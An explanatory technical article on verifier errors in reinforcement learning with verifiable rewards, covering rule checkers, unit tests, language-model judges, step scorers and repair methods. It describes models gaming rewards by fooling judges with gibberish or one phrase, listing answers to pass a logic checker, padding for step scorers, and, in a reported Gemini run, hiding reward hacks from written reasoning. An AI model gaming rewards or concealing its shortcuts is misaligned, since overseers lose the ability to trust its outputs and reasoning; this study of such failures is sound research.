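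Models write some of Xin's rewrites more often than others, so error rates in training depend on which forms they use. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three rule-based checkers on responses from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. When the checkers accepted an answer, it was right at least 99 percent of the time. But on four mathematics datasets, Math-Verify rejected 5 to 12 percent of right answers, and a simpler checker based on text matching rejected 8 to 22 percent. On general science questions, the three checkers rejected 42 to 65 percent of right answers. One rejected answer was 45°, where the reference answer was π/4.

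Rule-based checkers also rejected more correct answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues explain that these models solve more complex questions, whose answers are harder to compare.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker called Prime Verifier had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5 percent of these responses were right. This percentage differs from the false-negative rate, which is the share of right answers that the checker rejects. Suppose a model gives 800 right and 200 wrong answers, and the checker rejects all the wrong ones and 125 of the right ones. Then 125 of the 325 rejections, or 38.5 percent, are mistakes, but the false-negative rate is 125 out of 800, or 15.6 percent.

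These mistakes remove training signal. Early in one of the team's training runs, Prime Verifier marked all eight rollouts wrong for half of the prompts, while the language models used as checkers did so for only 35 percent. For the 15 percent of prompts that make up the difference, the model being trained had solved the problem at least once but learned nothing, because every reward was zero.

### What unit tests miss

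For a programming problem, the checker runs the model's program on a set of inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Suppose the task is to decide whether a number is prime, and the tests use 7, 8 and 13. A program that only checks whether the number is odd passes all three, but it would wrongly classify 9 as prime. Unit tests can also reject correct programs, for instance when the expected output is wrong or the time limit is too short.

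*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how many wrong programs pass the public tests of three programming benchmarks. The tests accepted 9 to 18 percent of the wrong programs written by two Qwen3 models. When few programs are right, even a low rate can mean that most accepted programs are wrong. On TACO, about two thirds of the accepted programs were wrong, and the figures imply that only about 6 percent of the smaller model's programs were right.

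Adding tests catches more wrong programs but introduces new errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and an extended version with about 105 additional tests per task. Of the base model's programs that passed the original tests, 15.3 percent failed the additional ones. Zhang also examined all 2,821 programs that earned a reward during training but failed the additional tests, and confirmed that 48 percent were wrong. Most of the others failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs, differences in convention or resource limits.

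### Language models as judges

A language model judge reads the response or the extracted answer, usually next to the reference answer, and writes a verdict. It can recognize that 45° equals π/4 without a rule for converting units. But it can get the conversion wrong, and the text it reads can influence the verdict.

Huang and colleagues tested this influence with 13 kinds of text that contained no right answer, such as gibberish or an assurance that the answer is correct. One judge accepted one kind of text 77.9 percent of the time, the highest rate for any pairing. Larger judges usually accepted such text less often. Two judges trained to give a verdict without first writing out their reasoning accepted the main kinds of misleading text at most about 1 percent of the time. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives misleading text more opportunity to influence the verdict.

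The table compares false-negative and false-positive rates. The rates from Cai and colleagues are as Gupta and Joshi report them in their survey.

| Checker and test | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% | Cai and colleagues |
| Language model judge, MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% | Cai and colleagues |
| Public unit tests, three benchmarks | 0% by construction | 9–18% | Xu, He and colleagues |
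| Checks of format and allowed values, logic puzzles | 0% by construction | 44–65% | Xu, He and colleagues |
| Qwen3 models looking for errors in their own solutions, olympiad problems | Under 1% (calculated) | 88–91% | Xu, He and colleagues |

A rule for comparing answers accepts only the forms its designers anticipated, so it rejects correct answers in unfamiliar forms. Unit tests make the opposite mistake, passing programs with bugs that the test writers didn't anticipate. A language model judge has no fixed list of acceptable forms or failures, so it can recognize unusual correct answers, but it can also accept text that only resembles a correct answer.

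Each group has exceptions. The logic checks in the table are rules, but they accept many wrong answers because they test only whether a solution has the right format and uses allowed values. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which a language model wrote tests to repair a test suite, and 62 percent of those tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. They also cite a reward model that rejected 39.2 percent of right answers and accepted only 2.0 percent of wrong ones. Huang and colleagues tested a judge with 1.5 billion parameters that rejected 22 to 28 percent of right answers, more than Math-Verify did, because small models can overthink simple comparisons.

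### When a better judge trains a worse model

Rules rarely accept wrong answers, so developers can keep the answers a rule accepts and send only the rejected ones to a judge model. Suppose a rule rejects 12 percent of right answers and accepts no wrong ones. If the judge recovers half of the rejected right answers and accepts 5 percent of the wrong ones, the hybrid checker's false negative rate falls to 6 percent, but its false positive rate rises to 5 percent. The model being trained can then earn rewards by fooling the judge.

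Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, first with Math-Verify alone and then with a hybrid that added the 1.5-billion-parameter judge. The hybrid raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3 percent and lengthened training by 25.7 percent. The team then fine-tuned the judge on about 20,000 examples of correct verdicts. On answers that Math-Verify had rejected, the judge's recall rose from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73.

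Training with this more accurate judge eventually collapsed. After about 450 iterations, the judge's rewards rose sharply, but the rewards GPT-4o would have given did not rise with them and later fell steeply. The model had learned to answer with a single symbol or a long stretch of gibberish, which the judge accepted. Even the best checkpoint scored only 55.6 percent. On general science questions, training with the same judge lowered the model's score slightly, from 36.4 to 35.9 percent, while training with Math-Verify alone raised it to 41.4 percent.

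The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted its accuracy during training, because training changed which answers it had to evaluate. The original judge was also easy to fool in the team's tests, but the model didn't exploit this during training. Huang and colleagues suspect a stronger model might. One of the judges that give a verdict without reasoning held up better. In a hybrid checker, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training.

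*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges also accept responses that contain only a symbol or a generic phrase that normally introduces a solution. Gupta and Joshi report that in one training run with such a judge, 94 percent of the model's outputs were eventually the same introductory phrase with no solution. In another experiment they describe, five of ten runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty responses.

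### Why leaky unit tests did little harm

Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 MBPP tasks, one rewarded by the original tests and the other by the additional ones. Zhang ran each version five times for 400 steps. The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward, but on 292 new tasks the model trained with the additional tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with a 90 percent confidence interval from −0.42 to +0.74.

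The original tests sometimes favored faulty programs. In 12 percent of the groups where at least one program passed, every passing program failed the additional tests. But the share of faulty programs among those rewarded did not grow, even when Zhang extended training to 800 steps. Most of the characteristic wrong outputs had already appeared in samples from the untrained model. Two other model families also showed no large loss on new tasks.

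A likely reason is that the errors had little in common. The task with the most wrong programs had 55, all different. Reinforcing one of them teaches the model little that would earn a reward on another task. The result comes from small models and short training, so it doesn't show that leaky tests are harmless for stronger models.

### One shortcut for every logic task

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied a checker that a model can exploit on every task. Each task lists several trains with their features and directions, east or west. The model has to find a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker applies the proposed rule to these trains and compares the results with the directions given in the task. A model can pass without finding any general rule by listing the answers, as in "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west".

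Helff and colleagues detect this by renaming the trains and cars while keeping their properties, which breaks a list that mentions train 0 but not a general rule. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, one with the original check as the reward and one with the renamed check. For the copy trained with the original check, scores on the two checks began to diverge around step 250. By step 500, it scored about 3.5 points higher on the original check than on the renamed one, out of a maximum of 10. For the copy trained with the renamed check, the gap stayed close to zero.

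The team also found such lists in the output of released models. GPT-5 nano passed the original check but failed the renamed one on 184 of the 250 hardest tasks, compared with one task for GPT-5. No model trained without outcome rewards did this, but neither did two of the OLMo models trained with them, so outcome rewards don't always lead to the shortcut.

The training record alone doesn't reveal such problems. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) considers everything a developer could log, including prompts, responses, rewards and gradients. If an accepted answer were wrong instead of right, the checker would give it the same reward, and training would produce the same record. Detecting the error requires information from outside the record, which in these experiments came from GPT-4o, additional tests or the renamed trains.

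### Repairing the checker

TinyV, a checker that Xu, Li and colleagues developed, reduces false negatives. The 1.5-billion-parameter model outputs only "True" or "False", and the software runs it only when Prime Verifier rejects an answer. Adding it raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on four benchmarks from 51.8 to 54.5 percent and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's from 57.2 to 60.0 percent, while increasing the resources needed for training by only 6 percent.

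For Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all of the gain came from HardVerify-Math, a benchmark the team built from problems whose answers are hard to check. The model's score there rose from 58.6 to 68.7 percent, while its scores on the other three benchmarks changed by about 1 point or less. Those three scores may understate the benefit because the team graded them with Prime Verifier, which can reject answer formats that TinyV had rewarded. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has reported how often TinyV accepts wrong answers.

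How much a better checker helps also depends on the training problems. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong language model judge matters most when answers are hard to verify. It makes less difference on DeepScaleR, probably because many of its answers are plain numbers.

Cai and colleagues use a small judge model to estimate how often a rule-based checker rejects correct answers, and then adjust the training update for that rate. According to Gupta and Joshi, this improved scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points over training on the checker's results alone. They also report that training a judge on misleading text it had previously accepted prevented all eight collapses caused by false positives in one set of experiments, but a new search still found text that the retrained judge wrongly accepted.

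Xu, He and colleagues leave the checker unchanged and train only on its rejections, which are more reliable than its acceptances. Their method, NOPO, makes rejected responses less likely and multiplies the update by the share of responses in the group that the checker accepted. If two of eight responses pass, the multiplier is 0.25. If none pass, the group has no effect on training, because rejections alone don't show what the model should do instead. Across five benchmarks in programming, logic and mathematics, Qwen3-4B's pass@16 averaged 52.9 percent with NOPO and 48.9 percent with GRPO. For Qwen3-8B, the averages were 52.1 and 48.3 percent.

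### A perfect checker still accepts flawed positives

None of these repairs stops a checker from rewarding flawed positives, because even a perfect checker has to accept 75 percent in the 64-liter tank problem, however the model reached it. Correcting false negatives can also increase the number of flawed positives that earn a reward. If the model gets its answer by crossing out the digits and writes "three quarters", a strict rule might reject the answer for its format, while TinyV would ideally accept it.

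The renaming test works because the answer to each of Helff and colleagues' tasks is a method, which the checker can apply to another version of the problem. More unit tests can expose a faulty program for the same reason. The answer "75 percent" is only a number, so a checker cannot test it on a tank of 24 liters that loses 12, where crossing out digits would give the wrong result. The checker would have to read the solution to find the invalid step.

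## Rewarding individual steps and how step scorers are exploited

A process reward model, or step scorer, could give the crossing-out in the 64-liter problem a low score even though the final answer, 75 percent, is correct. But step scorers make mistakes, and models trained on their scores have learned to exploit those mistakes with padding, stock phrases and empty answers. Most methods that limit this exploitation let the answer checker overrule the scorer, so correct answers with flawed reasoning often keep full credit.

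### Three ways to train a step scorer

Developers usually build a step scorer by replacing a language model's last layer with one that outputs a score after each step. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training first the new layer alone and then the whole network on PRM800K, a public dataset in which people marked individual steps as right or wrong. The scorer reached an average F1 score of 57.5 on ProcessBench, the test of finding the first wrong step.

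Human labels are expensive, so many developers instead use Monte Carlo labels, which give the fraction of continuations from a step that reach the correct final answer. The crossing-out in the 64-liter problem would get a Monte Carlo label of about 0.95, even though a person would mark it as wrong.

PRIME, a method from 2025, needs no step labels. It uses a second language model $\pi_\phi$ as the scorer and gives each token the reward

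$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $\beta$ is a scaling constant and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model. If the scorer gives a token a probability of 0.30, the reference model gives it 0.20, and $\beta$ is 0.05, the reward is +0.02. Training adjusts the scorer so that these rewards add up to a high total for rollouts with right answers and a low total for the others. The rewards are called implicit because they are a by-product of predicting the outcome. PRIME keeps training the scorer on new rollouts, so the scorer can adapt as the policy changes. But Cheng and colleagues point out that implicit rewards still rely heavily on checked answers. A shortcut that reliably leads to right answers can therefore earn a positive implicit reward.

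### Adding up scores or taking the lowest

The simplest way to use step scores is to average them and mix the average with the outcome reward. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, describe an earlier method of this kind, in which a solution with $M$ steps gets the reward

$$r_{\mathrm{mix}} = \frac{\lambda}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} r_m + (1-\lambda)\, r_{\mathrm{outcome}}$$

GRPO then calculates the advantage as usual, so every token in the rollout still gets the same credit. Suppose a scorer trained on human labels gives +0.9 to valid steps and −0.8 to the crossing-out. The five steps of the 64-liter solution then average 0.56. With $\lambda = 0.5$, this flawed solution gets a reward of 0.78, which is less than the 0.95 for a sound solution but far more than the 0.28 for a wrong answer with the same step scores.

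To give steps different credit, reinforcement learning usually adds up the rewards from each step onward. PURE, the method that Cheng and colleagues propose, uses the lowest score instead:

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

where $w$ is the step with the lowest score. For the 64-liter solution, the two rules give the following credit before any baseline:

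| Step | Score | Sum of this and later scores | Credit under PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the share lost as a fraction | +0.9 | +2.8 | −0.8 |
| 2. Cross out the shared digit | −0.8 | +1.9 | −0.8 |
| 3. Subtract from 1 | +0.9 | +2.7 | 0 |
| 4. Convert to 0.75 | +0.9 | +1.8 | 0 |
| 5. Answer 75 percent | +0.9 | +0.9 | 0 |

When step scores are summed, the invalid step gets +1.9 because three valid steps follow it. If the model also restates the tank's volume in three harmless sentences that score 0.9 each, its total rises from 2.8 to 5.5, more than the 4.5 that a sound five-step solution earns. The lowest score stays at −0.8, compared with +0.9 for the sound solution, because adding a step can never raise the minimum.

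PURE also penalizes the correct setup in step 1, on the grounds that earlier steps led the model to the worst step. In practice, Cheng and colleagues use a smooth version of the rule. They multiply each score by a weight that is much larger for low scores, then add up the results with ordinary software. In this example, nearly all the weight falls on the crossing-out.

PURE can also add an outcome reward, from which it subtracts the mean reward of the other rollouts in the group. If four of eight rollouts are correct, the answer check contributes 1 − 3/7, or +0.57, to each correct one. The first two steps would then get −0.23 before the baseline for the step scores is applied. Adding the two signals can therefore penalize an invalid step in a solution with the right answer, provided the scorer detects the error.

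### Results with PURE

Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 MATH problems, using different rewards. The average scores of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks were:

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 39.5% |
| Final answers only | 48.3% |
| Step scores only, lowest score | 49.3% |
| Step scores, plus final answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

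A model trained with PRIME from the same starting point scored 48.9 percent. PURE needed about 30 percent as many training steps with step scores as with outcome rewards to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500.

The combination's 5.0-point lead over final answers alone is less solid than it looks. One benchmark, AMC23, accounts for 4.5 of those points, with the score rising from 60.0 to 82.5 percent. The team also reported the best checkpoint of each run. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, the lead was 3.8 points, spread over four of the five benchmarks.

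### Rising scores, falling accuracy

When Cheng and colleagues added up the step scores, the run collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the average benchmark score had fallen to around 30 percent, well below the untrained model's. In one example, the scorer gave high scores to three opening steps in which the model planned its approach and low scores to the wrong calculations that followed. Adding up the scores reinforced the planning and discouraged the calculations, so the model learned to plan without solving the problem.

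Using the lowest score only delayed the problem. Around training step 270, answer accuracy dropped sharply while the step scores kept rising. The model had learned to write nothing, or only an irrelevant phrase such as "Thank you." The scorer rates each step using only the text up to that point, so it gave these responses high scores even though no solution followed. Using the lowest score removes the reward for padding, but each additional step is another chance of a low score, which encourages the model to write as little as possible.

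In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found the same behavior with a different scorer. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME, using only step scores as the reward. When the scorer was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which is trained to locate the first error, the reward was the lowest step score in the solution. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to zero. The model answered every problem with a single sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step, which contained no mistake for the scorer to penalize.

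A second scorer, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, estimates the chance of success, and the team used its score for the last step. The reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3 to 4 percent. The model wrote elaborate solutions with flawed reasoning. To find out how much of the reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had another model reword solutions to the 2025 AIME without changing the mathematics:

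| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43 percent. The rest doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning, since accuracy hardly changed. The AIME is extremely hard for a model of this size, so even an accurate scorer might not have raised accuracy much. The experiment shows that the reward can rise without the answers improving, but not how often this happens on problems the model can learn to solve.

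*VeriGate* compares final-answer and step-score rewards on easier problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 71.11 percent on GSM8K when trained on final answers and 31.16 percent when trained on the product of its step scores. But with the 7-billion-parameter version, the two results were nearly the same, at 92.33 and 92.00 percent.

*VeriGate* also used a second scorer, Math-Shepherd, to rate the 1.5-billion-parameter model's solutions to hard problems. The copy trained on products averaged 0.51 from the scorer used in training but only 0.03 from Math-Shepherd. A gap like this can reveal exploitation, but it may not appear if both scorers have the same weakness.

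Answer checks don't reliably prevent collapse either. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in a run that also rewarded some correct answers, the model began to write long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted. Training collapsed within five updates. Adding a filter that gave such solutions zero reward hardly helped, because the model then repeated itself in ways the filter didn't detect.

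### Limiting what step scores can change

Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, keep the outcome dominant with a method called PROGRS. It computes one step-based score $S_i$ for each rollout and adds it to the ordinary advantage:

$$A_i = A_i^{\mathrm{outcome}} + \lambda \tilde{S}_i, \qquad \tilde{S}_i = \begin{cases} S_i & \text{if the answer is right} \\ S_i - \bar{S}_{\mathrm{wrong}} & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

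where $\bar{S}_{\mathrm{wrong}}$ is the average score of the wrong rollouts in the group. In one example, the model had to find the largest possible value of a fraction with four positive variables. It assumed that all four were equal and got 3/4 instead of the correct $(1+\sqrt{5})/4$, or about 0.81. The solution was fluent and scored 0.736, but the other wrong solutions also scored well. Subtracting their average of 0.643 left a bonus of only 0.093 before multiplication by $\lambda$.

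With a model of 1.5 billion parameters and eight rollouts per problem, PROGRS reached 74.9 percent on MATH-500. Training with outcome rewards alone reached 68.4 percent, and training with uncentered step scores reached 67.8, so the step scores helped only when they were centered. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PROGRS led on MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench, but one of the two outcome-only baselines did better on both AIME exams and on AMC23, where it scored 66.0 percent and PROGRS scored 57.0.

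Correct rollouts keep their uncentered score, which is never negative, so a rollout that reaches the correct answer through flawed reasoning gets at least as much credit as it would without the step scores. A sound solution gets more credit than a flawed one if the scorer detects the flaw. But the scorer in Rezaei Ravari and colleagues' experiments predicts the chance of success, so it may also give a high score to a shortcut that reliably produces the correct answer.

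The Process Consistency Filter (PROF), introduced in *Beyond Correctness* (2025), uses step scores to choose which rollouts to train on. It generates more rollouts than it needs, averages each one's step scores, and adjusts the average for the number of steps. It then removes rollouts whose step scores conflict with the answer check, meaning correct answers with low scores and, in one variant, wrong answers with high scores. Another variant removes wrong answers at random.

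PROF can therefore keep a flawed positive from being reinforced, although it removes the rollout instead of penalizing it. Averaging can also obscure a single bad step. With the scores from the earlier example, one invalid step lowers the average from 0.9 to 0.56 in a five-step solution, but only to about 0.82 in a 20-step one. A long flawed solution could rank above a sound one whose steps the scorer rates at 0.8.

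VeriGate consults the step scorer only when every rollout in a group fails, which is when GRPO has nothing to learn from. Before training, this was the case for 45.6 percent of MATH prompts with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The researchers compared several versions on six benchmarks. Averaging their reported scores gives:

| Reward for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Average score |
|---|---|
| Final answers only | 24.8% |
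| Product of step scores | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only when every rollout fails | 26.7% |
| Credit for each step on every prompt, without final answers | 21.7% |
| Credit for each step, only when every rollout fails (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

Restricting the scorer to failed groups made the largest difference. With that restriction, even the product of the scores, which had done badly alone, slightly outperformed outcome rewards. More than two thirds of VeriGate's 3-point gain over outcome rewards came from one benchmark, AMC.

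VeriGate calculates a step's advantage by adding its score to the scores of all later steps and comparing this sum with the average of such sums in the group. The researchers prove that the advantages stay the same if a writing style raises all the sums by the same amount or multiplies them by the same positive factor. The proof doesn't cover extra steps, which raise the sums only for the steps before them. A step's advantage also depends on its position. If every solution in a group had five steps that each scored 0.9, the first step would get an advantage of +1.41 and the last −1.41.

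VeriGate uses the scorer only when none of the answers is correct, so it never changes the credit a correct answer receives. The researchers justify this by the scorer's unreliability. On difficult problems from the DAPO dataset, the scorer gave low scores to many solutions with correct answers, which they interpret as a mismatch between its scores and actual correctness. But some of these solutions may have been flawed positives that deserved low scores, and the answers alone aren't enough to determine whether they were.

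### Sparing the valid part of a wrong solution

Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), proposed by Liu and colleagues in *Save the Good Prefix*, uses the scorer only to find the first mistake in a solution with a wrong answer. The steps before that mistake form the valid prefix. In a sample of 3,000 such solutions, 88 percent had a valid prefix of at least one step, and the prefix made up 34 percent of the steps on average.

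To test whether these prefixes were useful, the team had a model attempt each 2025 AIME problem 32 times, then continue 32 times from the valid prefix of each failed attempt. On 8 of the 30 problems, every original attempt failed but at least one continuation succeeded. The comparison favors the prefixes, because each of these problems had 32 original attempts but up to 1,024 continuations. Some of the successes may also have been lucky.

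VPPO gives the prefix of a wrong solution a reward of $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, and gives the remaining tokens zero. It then subtracts the group's average. For instruction-tuned models, Liu and colleagues set a prefix's advantage to zero if it is negative, so that training never discourages valid steps.

*CLIFF* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger language model, the teacher, to look for the first mistake in each wrong solution. The teacher first solves the problem. If its answer is wrong, CLIFF uses ordinary GRPO for that problem. Otherwise, the teacher compares the wrong solutions with its own. CLIFF then sets the advantage to zero for the part of each wrong solution before the first mistake, keeps the negative advantage on the rest, and shifts all advantages so that they average zero over the group's tokens.

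Suppose that half of a group's answers are correct, all rollouts are equally long, and the valid prefix makes up 40 percent of each wrong solution. The advantages are then:

| Method | Correct answer, sound or flawed | Valid prefix of a wrong solution | Rest of a wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| VPPO with $\alpha = 0.5$ | +0.4 | −0.1, or 0 with the floor | −0.6 |
| Cliff | +0.8 | −0.2 | −1.2 |

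Both methods remove most of the penalty on the correct setup in the 24-liter problem. But in the 64-liter problem, they reinforce the crossing-out exactly as much as the valid steps.

Han and colleagues tested how well teachers judge solutions, using 50 correct and 50 wrong rollouts. When the teachers had a correct reference solution, they agreed with the answer checker on 91 to 93 percent of the rollouts. They placed the first mistake an average of 1.2 to 3.8 sentences from where human experts did. With an incorrect reference solution, their agreement with the answer checker fell to between 51 and 81 percent.

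The teachers sometimes flagged solutions that the answer checker had accepted. Han and colleagues note that some of these solutions may have reached the right answer by guessing or flawed reasoning, and they describe examples where the teacher found such errors. Cliff doesn't use these flags, since its formula gives every accepted answer full credit. Across 12 combinations of models and tasks, Cliff improved on GRPO by 7 percent.

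### Matching steps to a reference solution

A reward for steps doesn't require a learned scorer. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, a program compared the calculations in each solution with those in the reference solution, and the reward was the share of steps that matched. The team trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with different mixtures of this reward and the outcome reward. GPT-4o helped to analyze the errors, and the team assessed the reasoning on 45 test questions:

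| Reward | Accuracy on the full test | Solutions with valid reasoning, 45 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 53.75% | 40% |
| Steps only | 63.73% | 22% |
| 90 percent steps, 10 percent outcome | 61.10% | 60% |

Rewarding only steps raised accuracy by 10 points over rewarding only outcomes, but fewer solutions had valid reasoning. The paper's abstract, however, describes the reasoning as more valid. The model wrote longer solutions, repeated steps and contradicted itself. The reward penalized length only when a solution had more than one and a half times as many steps as the reference.

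Adding a small outcome reward gave the best reasoning of the three. But accuracy didn't rise or fall steadily with the share of outcome reward. A mixture with 90 percent outcome reward reached only 49.30 percent accuracy, less than either reward alone. The validity results are also uncertain because they come from only 45 questions, so 22 and 40 percent are just 10 and 18 solutions. Another drawback of comparing steps with a reference is that a valid solution may not match if it takes a different route.

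### Penalties that change only what the model writes

A step scorer can score only the steps that the model writes down. If training penalizes a step, the model can stop relying on it or merely stop writing it. Google observed the second effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

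*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the total number of hacks also rose by 26 percent, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

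In a comparable run where the reasoning wasn't visible, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the other run. Google cites this result as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

The penalty in that run targeted shortcuts rather than invalid steps in mathematics, but a step scorer could create the same incentive. In the 64-liter problem, the model could stop mentioning the crossed-out digits and write only 16/64 = 1/4. Even an accurate scorer would accept that step because the equation is true.

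## Penalizing flawed solutions that reach the right answer

When a solution reaches the correct answer, a judge can read it as a whole, rather than scoring each step, and lower its reward if the reasoning is unsound. Ding and colleagues give an example of the kind of flaw such a judge has to catch. In a problem from the 2024 AIME, Alice picks a set A of positive integers, and Bob lists every finite set of positive integers whose largest element is in A. Bob's list has 2,024 sets, and the task is to find the sum of the elements of A. The model miscounted the sets, failed to reach 2,024, and settled on the numbers from 1 to 10, which add up to 55. The correct set is {4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11}, whose elements also add up to 55.

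### Training a judge to find the first error

Ding and colleagues' method, Flawed-Aware Policy Optimization (FAPO), needs a judge fast enough to read every rollout with a correct answer during training. To build one, the team collected solutions with correct answers from Llama and Qwen models and had Qwen3-32B make three attempts to mark the first error in each. They kept only the solutions on which all three attempts agreed, then used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model on these labels.

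The judge earns +1 for correctly deciding whether a solution is flawed and −1 otherwise. It could earn part of this reward by guessing, so it loses some reward if it correctly calls a solution flawed but misidentifies the first error. The deduction is the number of steps it is off by, divided by the number of steps in the solution. If the first error is in step 5 of 20 and the judge names step 9, it gets 1 − 4/20, or 0.8.

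Before training, the 4B model flagged 97.9 percent of the flawed solutions in FlawedPositiveBench, but only 69.4 percent of the solutions it flagged were flawed. Training lowered the share of flawed solutions it caught to 91.4 percent and raised the share of its flags that were correct to 87.5 percent. Both results are slightly better than Qwen3-32B's. False alarms matter because each one takes reward away from a sound solution.

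### How a flawed positive loses its advantage

Under FAPO, a sound solution with the right answer earns +1, a flawed positive earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −1. GRPO then calculates the advantages as usual. If $a$ is the share of sound solutions in a group and $b$ the share of wrong ones, the mean reward is $a-b$, so the advantage of a flawed positive is

$$\hat{A}_{\text{flawed}} = \frac{0-(a-b)}{\sigma} = \frac{b-a}{\sigma}$$

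This is positive as long as wrong answers outnumber sound solutions and negative once sound solutions outnumber wrong answers. Two groups of eight illustrate the change:

| | Early: 1 sound, 2 flawed, 5 wrong | Late: 5 sound, 2 flawed, 1 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Advantage, sound | +2.12 | +0.71 |
| Advantage, flawed positive | +0.71 | −0.71 |
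| Advantage, wrong | −0.71 | −2.12 |
| Any correct answer with outcome rewards | +1.29 | +0.38 |

The change happens separately in each group, so FAPO can still encourage flawed positives on hard problems late in training. Its penalty has no effect when a group contains no sound solution. With two flawed positives and six wrong answers, each flawed positive gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as with outcome rewards, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the smaller difference in reward between flawed positives and wrong answers.

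However, FAPO can correct flawed reasoning even when all the answers in a group are right. In a group of six sound solutions and two flawed positives, outcome rewards give every rollout an advantage of zero, while FAPO gives the sound ones +0.58 and the flawed ones −1.73.

### Results and cost

Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B with and without the penalty:

| Test | Score, outcome only | Score, FAPO | Flawed share of correct answers, outcome only | Flawed share, FAPO |
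|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 AIME | 38.9% | 42.4% | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| 2025 AIME | 29.5% | 33.5% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0% | 53.1% | 45.7% | 42.0% |

Each AIME gain amounts to about one problem out of 30. The average over six tests, including one in programming, rose from 51.0 to 54.8 percent. Qwen3-32B both measured the flawed shares and labeled the judge's training data, so the trained model may partly have learned to avoid only the flaws that Qwen3-32B detects. But people who checked 60 correct answers from each model also found fewer flawed ones with FAPO, 9 compared with 15. The improvement was smallest on GPQA-Diamond, the multiple-choice test.

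The judge took up 18 percent of the total training time in a run with short rollouts and 10 percent in one with rollouts of 12,000 tokens. Its share was smaller in the second run because it writes 3,000 to 4,000 tokens per solution even when the solution is much longer.

Solutions also became shorter under FAPO, which Ding and colleagues attribute to the model relying less on self-correction. They welcome this, but the judge is told to find the earliest error, with no exception for errors the model later corrects. The penalty may therefore discourage useful corrections as well as flawed arguments.

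The team also tried a finer reward, the share of steps before the first detected error. Scores rose early in training and then stalled because the model had learned to leave out steps it wasn't confident about. In the 64-liter problem, the flawed solution would earn 1/5 because its first error, the crossing-out, is in the second of five steps. Leaving that step out could earn the full reward.

### Scoring solutions against a rubric

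Mang and colleagues replace the outcome reward with a rubric-based score. For each training problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a 10-point grading rubric that targets the kinds of flaws the team had found, for example by requiring an explicit link between steps to prevent miracle steps. The criteria must work for any valid method. A model with 4 billion parameters, trained on solutions that Gemini had graded, then uses the problem and rubric to score each solution from 0 to 10.

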